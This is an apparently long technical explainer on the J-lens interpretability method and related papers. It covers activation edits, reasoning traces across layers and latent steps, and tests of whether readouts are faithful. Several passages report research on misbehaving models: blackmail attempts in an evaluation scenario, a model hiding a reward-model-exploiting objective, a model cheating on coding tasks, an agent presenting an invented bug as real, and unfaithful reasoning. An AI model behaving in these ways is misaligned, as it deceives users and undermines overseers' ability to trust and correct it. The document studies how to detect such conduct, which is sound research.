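As a control, Gurnee and colleagues removed random directions over the same layers as in the medium version. They report this control for two-hop accuracy and for next-word predictions on ordinary text, but not for the fourteen tasks. The control is also fairly mild. In a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors, ten random directions contain on average about 0.24 percent of an activation's squared length, while the strongest J-lens directions contain several percent. Removing the J-lens directions therefore disturbs the activation more, even if their content is irrelevant.

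Another of their experiments controls for the size of the edit. When they asked models to describe their stream of consciousness, ablating the J-space made the language much more detached and mechanical, while other perturbations of the same size had little effect. This rules out the size of the edit as the cause, at least in that experiment. For the fourteen tasks, the best evidence against a general disturbance is the uneven damage, because a general disturbance should also have lowered the scores in the first row.

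### Sparse autoencoder features and single neurons

The same edits work with directions from other sources. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, $f_i$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. To change one feature, we add the difference between the new and old activity:

$$\tilde{h} = h + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

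Setting $f_i'$ to 0 ablates the feature. Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in the activation, because the edit adds only the difference. If the feature was already inactive, nothing changes. Projecting out $d_i$ is a different edit, since it also removes any part of other features that overlaps with $d_i$.

Features can represent things that no single token names, but researchers first have to train the autoencoder and work out what each feature means. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature whose J-lens readout was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". It was most active on technical writing, such as a passage about measuring the Hubble constant, and the passages turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. Without the readout, a researcher might have labelled the feature "scientific prose". The feature was also active in the blackmail scenario. When they suppressed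 it there, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

They had obtained a similar result by ablating the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Sonnet 4.5 then called the scenario a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Nanda suggests a mundane explanation for at least part of this. Removing these directions makes the model less likely to write the words, and if it hasn't written "this is a test", that sentence can't influence what it does next. The two-hop experiments avoid this problem because the intermediate concept never appears in the text in either condition.

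For a single neuron in a feed-forward block, we change its activation from $a$ to $a'$, which changes the residual stream by

$$\tilde{h} = h + (a' - a)\, u$$

where $u$ is the fixed vector that the neuron writes. This requires no training and no estimated direction. The trouble, as *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, points out, is that a concept usually spreads over many neurons and one neuron may take part in several unrelated computations. Setting one neuron to zero would then remove only a fraction of "spider", along with parts of other concepts.

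Later layers also seem to respond less to what a single neuron writes than to a J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues passed vectors of equal length through the next feed-forward block and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random vectors did, while the vectors that neurons write produced outputs no larger than random ones did. They tested each vector without the rest of an activation, so the difference may be smaller in an ordinary run.

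## Following and altering reasoning steps across layers

A readout from one layer can contain a hidden step, but it doesn't show when the model computed that step or what it did next. A layer trace collects readouts from many layers and can suggest the order of the steps. Researchers can then test that order by editing the same concept at different layers.

### Building a trace

We start with a prompt whose intermediate concepts we can work out in advance, and choose which layers and token positions to read. At layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the lens gives every token $w$ a score $z_w$. We record the rank of each candidate concept $c$, which is one more than the number of tokens that score higher:

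$$r_c(\ell, t) = 1 + \#\{w : z_w(\ell, t) > z_c(\ell, t)\}$$

We then plot each candidate's rank against depth and note where it first reaches a chosen threshold, such as the top ten or first place. If the candidates reach the threshold in the order they are used in the calculation, the trace is consistent with a model that works step by step.

Tracking intermediate results from more than one possible route is helpful. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model could add first and get 21, then 42, then 49. It could also multiply out the brackets and add 8, 34 and 7. Tracking 8 and 34 as well as 21 and 42 would help to distinguish the two routes.

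The choice of position matters because a reasoning step may appear at an unrelated token. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as depth increased, then switched in the last layers to "edly", the next token to copy. When they also told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits, fruit words appeared at "ook" and the computed answer appeared at "on" instead. In tests of this kind, the computed answer and the concept the model was told to concentrate on rarely appeared at the same token, so a trace from one position could miss a step.

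### A sum in three steps

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and traced 21, 42 and 49 at the final token. None of the three appeared in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose in rank together until around layer 71, where 21 reached first place. (Layer numbers for the Claude models are percentages of depth.) The number 42 reached it about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

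To check this order, they changed one value at a time without using the lens. For 21, they averaged the activations over many prompts in which the bracket had some other value $v$, averaged them again over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \mu_\ell(v) - \mu_\ell(21)$$

If the model goes on to double this value and add 7, its answer should become $2v + 7$, which is 67 when $v = 30$. They repeated the edit at every sampled layer and compared the score of this answer with the score of 49.

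| Value | Where it reaches first place in the readout | Where replacing it changes the answer | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | about layer 71 | about layer 71 | $2v + 7$ |
| 42 | about eight layers later | about layer 79 | $v + 7$ |
| 49 | final layers | last few layers | $v$ |

The close match is good evidence for the order, since the two methods obtain their directions differently. Replacing 21 well after layer 71 had no effect, presumably because the model had already used it. Replacing it well before layer 71 also had no effect, perhaps because later layers still computed 21 from the prompt and undid the edit. However, the 25 sampled layers are about 4 percentage points apart, so the timing is coarse, and the gap between 21 and 42 is only two samples.

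Swaps on Sonnet 4.5, given the same sum, suggest that the numbers in the ordered trace are intermediate results rather than rough guesses at the answer that later layers refine. The order alone could not distinguish the two. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, so later layers must have applied different operations to it.

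Gurnee and colleagues also drew an attribution graph for this sum. Its nodes are the J-lens vectors that sparse decomposition finds at each layer, and its edges are derivative-based estimates of how much each node contributes to nodes in the next layer. The graph contained a "doubled" node but none for the number 2. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, the value of 21 × 3 + 7. The model therefore seems to have combined "times" and "2" into one operation.

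The graph showed much less about the first addition. The number 21 appeared already computed, and swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers had almost no effect on the answer. This addition apparently happens outside the J-space, and the J-lens can show only its result. Across the whole graph, most of the influence on the output passed through parts of the activations that the lens doesn't label. Some nodes also needed interpretation, because the decomposition can select a similar but incorrect concept while the right one is still forming. The node for 21, for example, also included "26" and "29".

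### Which layers to read

Readouts from some depths are more useful than others. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found a usable band from about layer 38 to layer 92. Four measurements changed near its edges:

| Measurement | Before the band | Within the band | After the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
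| Excess kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest | near zero | high | falls |
| How often the same top token persists across nearby positions | near chance | well above chance | falls towards chance |
| Share of the activation's dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | small | large | rises a little further |

On this account, the early layers process the input, the band holds more abstract concepts that persist from token to token, and the final layers prepare the next token. Sampling only some of the layers probably makes the band's edges look sharper than they are.

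All four measurements depend on the lens, so they could also mean that the lens fails in early layers. The last row supports this explanation, because if the J-lens vectors occupy only a few dimensions, they will miss any concept that lies mostly in the others.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries, $(1 - \alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. At each layer they measured how far the activation lay along the line from pure B to pure A:

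$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha) - h(0)) \cdot (h(1) - h(0))}{\lVert h(1) - h(0) \rVert^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In early layers it rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so an even mixture gave a share near 0.5. From about layer 38, it was usually close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them, as if the model had selected one country. The experiment covered 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences.

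So the model's processing does change at about the depth where the lens becomes useful, though gradually, between about layers 21 and 42. This change doesn't show that earlier layers lack nameable concepts. When the input was not a mixture, even the J-lens could read the country a few layers into the network. The R-lens found concepts near the start of several open models. The band therefore seems to reflect both a change in the model and a weakness of the J-lens.

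Measuring the band again for a new model would be safer than copying these percentages. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), for example, Wang and Reid edited layers 24 to 48 of the 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, or about 38 to 75 percent of its depth. Reading several layers within the band is also worthwhile. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, Gurnee and colleagues found about six concepts at a time across the whole band, but only one or two at layer 79.

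### Edits whose effect depends on depth

Editing a concept over different ranges of layers shows when the model uses it. On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Gurnee and colleagues report a median difference of "approximately 17 percent", which seems to mean 17 percentage points of depth, or four of their sampled layers.

This result addresses a possible flaw in the swaps. The J-lens vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", and the one for "ant" some of the vector for "6". For example, suppose that

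$$v_{\text{spider}} = a + 0.2\,v_8, \qquad v_{\text{ant}} = b + 0.2\,v_6$$

Swapping "spider" for "ant" adds a multiple of $v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}}$, which equals $(b - a) + 0.2(v_6 - v_8)$. The last term is a weak version of swapping "8" for "6". If this term alone changed the answer, the edit should work at the same depths as swapping the answer directly. It works earlier, which counts against this explanation. The comparison covers only successful swaps on one model, and because it uses a median, the term could still contribute on individual prompts.

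The same concept can also have different effects at different depths. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence that described a country and had to name either that country or a different one. One sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Gurnee and colleagues kept 63 items on which the model did both tasks well, and removed the J-lens vector for the implied country, "France" in this example.

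| Layers edited | When the model should name the concept | When the model should avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54 | almost no change | names it about five times as often |
| 75–92 | names it less often | names it even less often than before |

In the later layers, the vector seems to prepare the model to output "France". In the earlier ones, the model apparently uses it to identify which country to avoid. Removing another concept from the same category with an equally large edit affected avoidance much less. A trace would show only that "France" is present in both ranges, not that the model uses it differently in each.

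### Looking for unfaithful reasoning

A trace can also cover a model's written reasoning, with layers on one axis and stages of the text on the other. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used such traces to classify reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. Its method, VERITAS, divides each piece of reasoning into five stages of equal length and averages the activations at sentence and clause boundaries within each stage.

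The method first needs a set of words to track, which Wang and colleagues call anchors. They took questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful piece of reasoning, and averaged the difference in activations at every layer and stage. The anchors are the words whose J-lens vectors point most nearly in the direction of this difference, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new piece of reasoning, VERITAS computes the cosine between each averaged activation and each anchor's vector, and summarises the results in three ways:

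- Map gives the average strength of the anchors at each layer and stage.
- Profile gives the average strength of each anchor where it was informative.
- Dynamics measures whether the anchors' strengths keep changing in the same direction from one layer or stage to the next.

For Dynamics, suppose the strengths of two anchors go from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.4). Both changes are (0.1, 0.1), so the cosine between them is 1. If the strengths had returned to (0.1, 0.2) at the last step, the cosine would be −1. A logistic regression uses all these numbers to classify the reasoning.

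Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS on five datasets. BonaFide contains 1,016 pieces of reasoning in which a model followed a misleading hint, and counts reasoning as faithful if it admits this. The other four come from FaithCoT-Bench, where experts labelled reasoning about algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over the five datasets:

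| Method | Balanced accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Balanced accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | AUC, Qwen3-4B | AUC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 | 0.789 | 0.733 |
| Probe on the last reasoning token | 0.637 | 0.644 | 0.681 | 0.686 |
| Language model as judge | 0.575 | 0.502 | – | – |

The reported 16 percent gain over probes is relative and amounts to about 10 percentage points. The paper also reports a 28.4 percent gain over the judge, but its results imply about 38 percent.

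Neither baseline is strong. The judges were language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, much weaker than current models. The probes used one fixed layer, at about 28 percent of depth, but VERITAS used all the layers, and Wang and colleagues reported its results with the best combination of settings. They also weighted the two classes equally when training VERITAS but not the probes, which could help VERITAS on balanced accuracy. Its lead on Llama is half as large by AUC as by balanced accuracy.

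On FaithCoT-Bench, merging the layers of Qwen3-4B into seven groups lowered the classifier's balanced accuracy only from 0.695 to 0.693, so a coarse trace is nearly as useful as a detailed one.

A more basic limitation is that other models wrote most of the reasoning, and Wang and colleagues recorded activations from Qwen and Llama as they read the finished text. VERITAS may therefore detect how a model represents unfaithful text when reading it, rather than what went wrong when another model wrote it. Wang and colleagues also did not edit the activations, so their results show that the traces help classify reasoning, but not that any pattern in them causes unfaithfulness.

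### Models that reason in vectors

Some models replace written reasoning steps with vectors, called latent steps. The COCONUT training method feeds the model's last activation back in as the next input and gradually replaces written steps with latent ones. CODI trains a model so that its activations just before the answer match those of a version that writes out its reasoning. With both methods, researchers can trace a calculation across latent steps as well as layers.

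Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on arithmetic with known intermediate values. Each new value is the previous one times the next input, plus 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which becomes 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The logit lens could read the intermediate value at all six latent steps, with an average probability of 36 to 71 percent.

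Liang and Pan changed the second input, then copied activations from the original run back in, one position at a time. Patching the marker that opens the latent reasoning restored the right answer in every case. Patching the first latent step restored it in about 80 percent of cases, and patching the second in up to about 70 percent. Patching later steps never restored it, although the value was still readable there.

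The model may still use some of the later steps. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to any of the latent reasoning, accuracy fell to 3.8 percent. Restoring access to any one of the first four steps recovered most of the lost accuracy. The third and fourth steps can therefore supply the value, even though patching them one at a time had no effect, perhaps because the first two steps still supplied the wrong value. The last two steps made little difference in either test.

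Both intermediate values appeared in the latent steps when there were three operations, but usually only the last one or two appeared when there were four or more. Liang and Pan suggest that the model can skip earlier values because some inputs make them irrelevant. For example, multiplying by 10 reduces the 50 possible values to five, because the remainder after division by 50 depends only on the previous value's remainder after division by 5. With a prime number in place of 50, multiplying by anything except 0 keeps all the values distinct. Accuracy fell for primes, and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to read.

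On other tasks, models may hardly use their latent steps. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) studied models that had to decide which of two places could be reached through a network of connections. They changed one connection so that the other answer became correct, and measured how often a model that had been right before the edit switched to the new answer. During part of GPT-2's COCONUT training, accuracy rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent while this rate fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent. By the end of training, replacing all the latent steps with noise rarely changed the answer.

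The answer format also mattered. On grade-school mathematics, Jin and colleagues found that during training a COCONUT model became more sensitive to noise when it had to produce a number, and less sensitive when it chose between two options. The type of edit can matter too. In a CODI model based on Llama, replacing the latent steps with their averages changed 0.39 percent of answers, while replacing them with zeros changed 36.91 percent. Zeros may be so unlike normal latent steps that they disrupt the model in other ways.

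Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, found that steering latent reasoning steps can change more answers than removing them. Removing all the steps changed 10.7 percent of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7 percent. Small edits to an early step, aimed at producing a particular answer, changed 21.5 to 24.1 percent. Evidently, a model can respond to an edited latent step more than it depends on the original one.

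They also used several edits to improve performance on mathematics problems, and gained 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. One of these edits moves an early step in whatever direction makes the correct answer more likely. Finding that direction requires knowing the answer in advance, unless another method can estimate the direction, so the gains from this edit are weak evidence that it would be useful in practice.

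### Models that reuse their layers

A trace of a looped transformer has to follow each pass through the layers separately. Wang and Reid studied two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs a stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers a variable number of times (16 in this study), with two more layers before the core and two after it.

In these models an activation can be very far from the final layer, and a standard J-lens may lose the concept on the way. Wang and Reid therefore fitted several lenses, each aimed at the end of a different pass. For Huginn, they traced "Tokyo" in a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi:

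| Lens aimed at the end of pass | Passes in which "Tokyo" ranked first |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2–3 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 12 | 10–11 |
| 16 | 14–15 |

Someone using only the last lens would conclude that Huginn found the answer near the end, even though it was already readable in the second pass. Unevenly spaced lenses can also mislead. With only four lenses, concepts seemed to build up from pass to pass, but when Wang and Reid fitted a lens for every pass, the number of concepts stayed roughly level after the first few passes.

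In Ouro, the trace of reasoning steps starts again in each loop. For a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first loop showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear", and the second showed "Italy". Training makes the activation at the end of each loop suitable for predicting the next token, so the next loop has to rebuild the intermediate concept.

This affects how long an edit lasts. Wang and Reid repeated the test in which swapping one concept for another, such as one country for another, should change the answers to several questions. On Ouro, the swap succeeded in 38 percent of trials when they applied it in loops 2, 3 and 4. It succeeded in 21 percent when they applied it only in loop 2, 29 percent only in loop 3 and 25 percent only in loop 4. When an edit to loop 2 alone failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of that loop, then fell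 to rank 44 as the original answer returned to first place. The edit to loop 4 alone seems to have come too late, because the original answer was already well established.

Removing one concept's direction in loop 2 left all 42 originally correct answers correct, but removing ten directions left only six correct. The later loops could apparently restore one missing concept, but not most of what the lens could read.

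On Huginn, swaps worked only near the end. Editing only the last of three groups of passes succeeded 13 percent of the time, the same as editing all three, while editing only the second-to-last group succeeded 3 percent of the time. Without an edit, the model answered only 44 percent of these questions correctly. Wang and Reid attribute the weakness of earlier edits to the lens, whose directions are valid only within about two passes of the point they fitted it for. But each group had its own lens, so the directions in the second-to-last group should have been valid there. The model may have overwritten the edit.

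Further experiments by Wang and Reid suggest that "Tokyo" stays readable through all 16 passes because Huginn keeps recomputing it from the prompt, which it receives again in encoded form at every pass. When they cut off this input from pass 8 onwards, the typical rank of the hidden answer went from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to around 40,000. When they replaced the input with that of a different prompt, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at pass 12.

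## Tests of whether a readout reports what the model uses

Suppose the J-lens ranks "deceive" near the top on an unfamiliar prompt. The model may be planning to deceive someone, or may have noticed that someone else is lying. The word could also be an echo of the prompt, or noise. Four tests, each harder to pass than the last, help decide how much to trust such a readout.

| Test | In the spider example | What passing it supports |
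|---|---|---|
| Naming | "spider" ranks high when the hidden animal is a spider | The method can detect the concept |
| Silence | "spider" stays off the list when the hidden animal is something else | Finding the word on a new prompt is evidence that the concept is present |
| Intervention | Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes "8" to "6" | The model uses the concept to reach this answer |
| Completeness | No other step that affects the answer is missing from the list | A word's absence is evidence that the model isn't using the concept |

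The J-lens passes the naming test on many prompts with known hidden steps, though not convincingly on models as small as GPT-2.

Avoiding false positives matters most when a concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts involve deception, and a readout names deception in 80 percent of those and in 5 percent of the rest. It would be right in 80 transcripts and wrong in 495, so only about 14 percent of the transcripts it flags would involve deception.

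Researchers can't determine from an intervention on one task whether the model uses what the readout reports on other tasks, as the swap of "Spanish" for "French" showed. Completeness is the hardest property to establish, because researchers can find only the omissions they think to look for.

### False alarms

Measuring false alarms requires a model whose hidden behaviour is already known. A forum commenter replying to Nanda's review tried this with a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B. The target model's answers sometimes followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and the commenter tried to detect this from the readout.

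| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| J-lens, held-out examples | 0.746 |
| Word counts, giving rare words more weight | 0.690 |
| J-lens, same questions without the hint | 0.591 (interval 0.532–0.659) |

The J-lens did not beat the word counts by the margin the commenter had set in advance. For the last row, the commenter removed the hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions, so there was no hidden behaviour to find. The commenter describes 0.591 as chance but doesn't name the metric, which is probably AUC. If so, the interval lies slightly above chance, and the questions alone may slightly help predict which hints the model will follow.

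The J-lens scored 0.620 when the commenter deleted the model's written reasoning and 0.59 when the commenter deleted a random stretch of the same length. With the reasoning deleted, verbalizers trained on the same model gave a constant answer. The J-lens did better, but 0.620 is not far above the score on questions with nothing to detect. These results come from one informal forum report on one model.

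A readout can also separate two sets of prompts for the wrong reason, such as a difference in topic. *A topic detector not a lie detector*, a pilot study of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, paired 95 questions on which the model tends to follow political guidelines with harmless counterparts. For example, it paired a question about whether Taiwan is a sovereign country with one about Iceland. The study measured how strongly words such as "Taiwan" appeared in the readout when the model's answer avoided the sensitive statement. For proper nouns, this measure separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for the logit lens. When the study pooled all types of word, the AUC was 0.55.

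The high score for proper nouns came mostly from the topic. Questions about China that were unrelated to the guidelines produced 89 percent of the signal. Comparisons with benign controls gave AUCs of 0.513 for "Taiwan", 0.581 for "Hong" and 0.446 for "Kong", all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The study then trained the model on 17,439 answers that followed the guidelines. The signal was expected to fall if the model came to believe them, but it rose to 130 percent of its original level for relevant words and 115 percent for irrelevant ones. This result is hard to interpret because the training may have taught the model only what to write. But the 89 percent figure alone shows that a strong "Taiwan" signal can't be used to tell whether the model is concealing anything.

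Gurnee and colleagues have better evidence that the J-lens can show no sign of an objective the model doesn't have. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model hid this objective from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained model.

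They also gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were common in its readouts and almost absent from those of a clean version. These words appeared even when the user asked for a function to validate credit-card numbers and there was no test to cheat on. They were also common in a version that had read documents about cheating but had not yet practised it. The readout may therefore reveal something about a model's training without showing that the model is cheating now.

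Nanda was impressed that the J-lens revealed the hidden objective, which had taken many researchers considerable effort to find by other means. But Nanda suspects that this kind of training can make a model constantly represent the narrow subject it was trained on. A bad objective acquired in ordinary training might not appear so plainly in the readout.

### Features that respond to the wording of reasoning

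Sparse autoencoder features have a similar problem. To find "reasoning features", researchers often look for ones that are more active on written reasoning than on other text. Such a feature might represent a reasoning process, or it might respond to words such as "wait" and "let us".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, explain why sparse training could favour the words. In their simplified account, an activation contains a fixed cue of size $a$ along one direction, plus variation of total size $b$ spread over $k-1$ other directions. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ on active features shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets the small ones to zero. On average, the squared length that survives from the spread-out part is at most

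$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose $a = b = 1$, there are 100 other directions, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64 percent of its squared length. The spread-out part has coordinates of about 0.1 each, below the cut-off of 0.2, so it keeps at most about 5 percent of its squared length. If reasoning takes many forms but usually comes with the word "wait", the autoencoder will mostly preserve "wait" rather than the reasoning.

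The test covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, mainly with Gemma 3 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. Each combination used the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. Inserting a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into the web text, for example three single words or one three-word phrase, noticeably raised the activity of 45 to 90 percent of the features.

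For features that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one might be detecting and wrote counterexamples. Some were ordinary texts in the style of reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay". Others paraphrased real reasoning without the usual phrases. None of the 248 features that went through this procedure met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

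The criteria are strict enough that a feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly would probably fail too, because the search could run for ten rounds. Trying the procedure on features known to be genuine would show how often it rejects them. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that models may spread reasoning over many features, which a test of single features can't detect.

Their steering experiment is less clear than they suggest. When they strengthened the top three features in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. They describe the effects as minimal changes or slight losses, but the first two drops are large. Even so, the drops don't show that the features represent reasoning, because strong steering can damage a model in many ways.

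### Changing the reasoning or changing the words

An edit is better evidence of use than a readout, but when the model writes a long reply, an edit can change what it does later simply by changing what it writes earlier. Nanda raises this possibility about the blackmail scenario, where removing directions for words such as "fake" may have changed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only by stopping it from writing "this is a test".

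Nanda still expects part of the effect to be real, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. A rough calculation supports this. About 52 of the 180 unedited runs didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to cause blackmail at the edited runs' rate of 7 percent, we would expect about four attempts among those 52 runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although they came from only six prompts. Runs that never mention a test may also differ in other ways.

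The same objection applies to another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections based on ethical principles when interrupted partway through a task. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real.

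After training, the J-lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "truth" before the model had written anything. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score back to 0.22, while the same edit left the original model at 0.25. This shows that the edit doesn't make every model less honest. But the original model admitted the invention less often before the edit, so the edit may have had fewer honest statements to remove.

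Experiments that change only a single-word answer avoid much of this problem. So does an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues disabled attention heads instead of removing words. They selected the 1 percent of heads in the usable band that copied J-lens vectors between tokens most strongly and accurately. Disabling these heads reduced how often the model reported a concept injected into the user's message from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. In ordinary text, disabling the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. The selected heads therefore seem to carry the concept to the place where the model reports it.

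### Finding out where the computation happens

When editing a vector changes a model's single-word answer, the vector may encode either an intermediate step or the answer itself. Suppose one part of a model sends a vector to another. If the vector encodes "spider", the receiving part still has to work out the number of legs, but if it encodes "8", the receiving part only passes on the answer. Cutting the connection would break the answer in both cases.

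He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, separate these possibilities by choosing prompts for which they predict different answers. They built AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module can read only who holds each object, and another can read only where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two. The modules exchange information only through a shared vector, which they update over four rounds for each token:

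$$b^{r+1} = \sum_e \pi_e^r\, p_e^r$$

Here $p_e^r$ is the message from module $e$ in round $r$ and $\pi_e^r$ is its learned weight.

In one example, the original prompt places Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The donor prompt gives the football to Bill and places him in the kitchen. He and Wu copy the message about the holder from the donor run into the original one. The answer should then be:

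- "room" if the receiving module ignores the message;
- "kitchen" if it passes on an answer already contained in the message;
- "hospital" if it takes "Bill" from the message and looks up Bill's location in its own records.

The donor question about the colour of the honey-making animal, from the discussion of interchange interventions, works in a similar way. He and Wu also tested the method on small networks whose design determined where the computation took place:

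| Model | Result of copying the message |
|---|---|
| Two networks built to pass on the answer | donor's answer in all 2,048 cases |
| Two networks built to combine information | combined answer in all 2,048 cases |
| Four main AFGW models | combined answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases |
| Two models in which one module reads every record | no change in 2,048 cases |
| AFGW variant trained to pass on the answer | donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases |
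| Same variant, trained on other data | combined answer in all 512 cases |

When nothing was copied, the main models gave the combined answer in 0.4 percent of cases. Both variants in the last rows failed when He and Wu switched off the shared vector. Both also gave the donor's answer every time after an ordinary patch, in which the donor's answer and the combined answer were the same. Only the three-answer test showed that the two variants worked differently.

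In the main models, switching off the shared vector lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that needed both sets of records, and by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one. He and Wu then examined the query that the receiving module uses to search its records. With the copied message still in place, restoring the original query brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Inserting the changed query without the copied message reproduced the message's effect equally often. The message therefore works by changing which record the module looks up.

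They also built a version with a second route between the modules. Switching off the shared vector then made one model lose only 22 of 512 answers and another only 6. Yet copying a message changed 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. So a model can use a channel even when removing it does little harm. Likewise, a model that can still do a task after J-space ablation could be using the J-space for that task in ordinary runs.

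He and Wu haven't applied the test to the J-space, though they call it a natural next target. Their closest test on an ordinary language model used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had to write a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Copying the name's representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. In this test they knew in advance where the name was, which is rarely true of a hidden step.

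The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. When they exchanged "France" for "China", the model gave the right new answer to several different questions, so the edit can't simply have inserted one finished answer. A more direct test could copy only the J-space part of an activation from the honey question about colour into the spider question. The answer "6" would suggest that the model had combined the new animal with the original request.

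### Concepts without their roles

The J-lens can miss information that the model plainly uses, and so fail the completeness test. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked only for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. It did appear, at three positions in the same passage, when they asked for the part of speech instead.

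A list of words may also omit how the concepts relate. The list would be the same whether a model plans to deceive its user or the user plans to deceive the model. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space records who does what to whom. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Of the three, only Gemma-3-27B-IT is trained to follow instructions.

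They wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. The sentences came in groups of four, so that each person appeared equally often as the one who acts and the one acted on, and equally often first and second. This prevents a probe from using word order. The sentences also used four grammatical constructions, such as active and passive. At about 75 percent of depth, Dawlah and colleagues trained probes to recover a person's role from different parts of the activation at the end of the sentence:

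| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything outside the J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random directions, same number as J-space part | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part, 16 vectors | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

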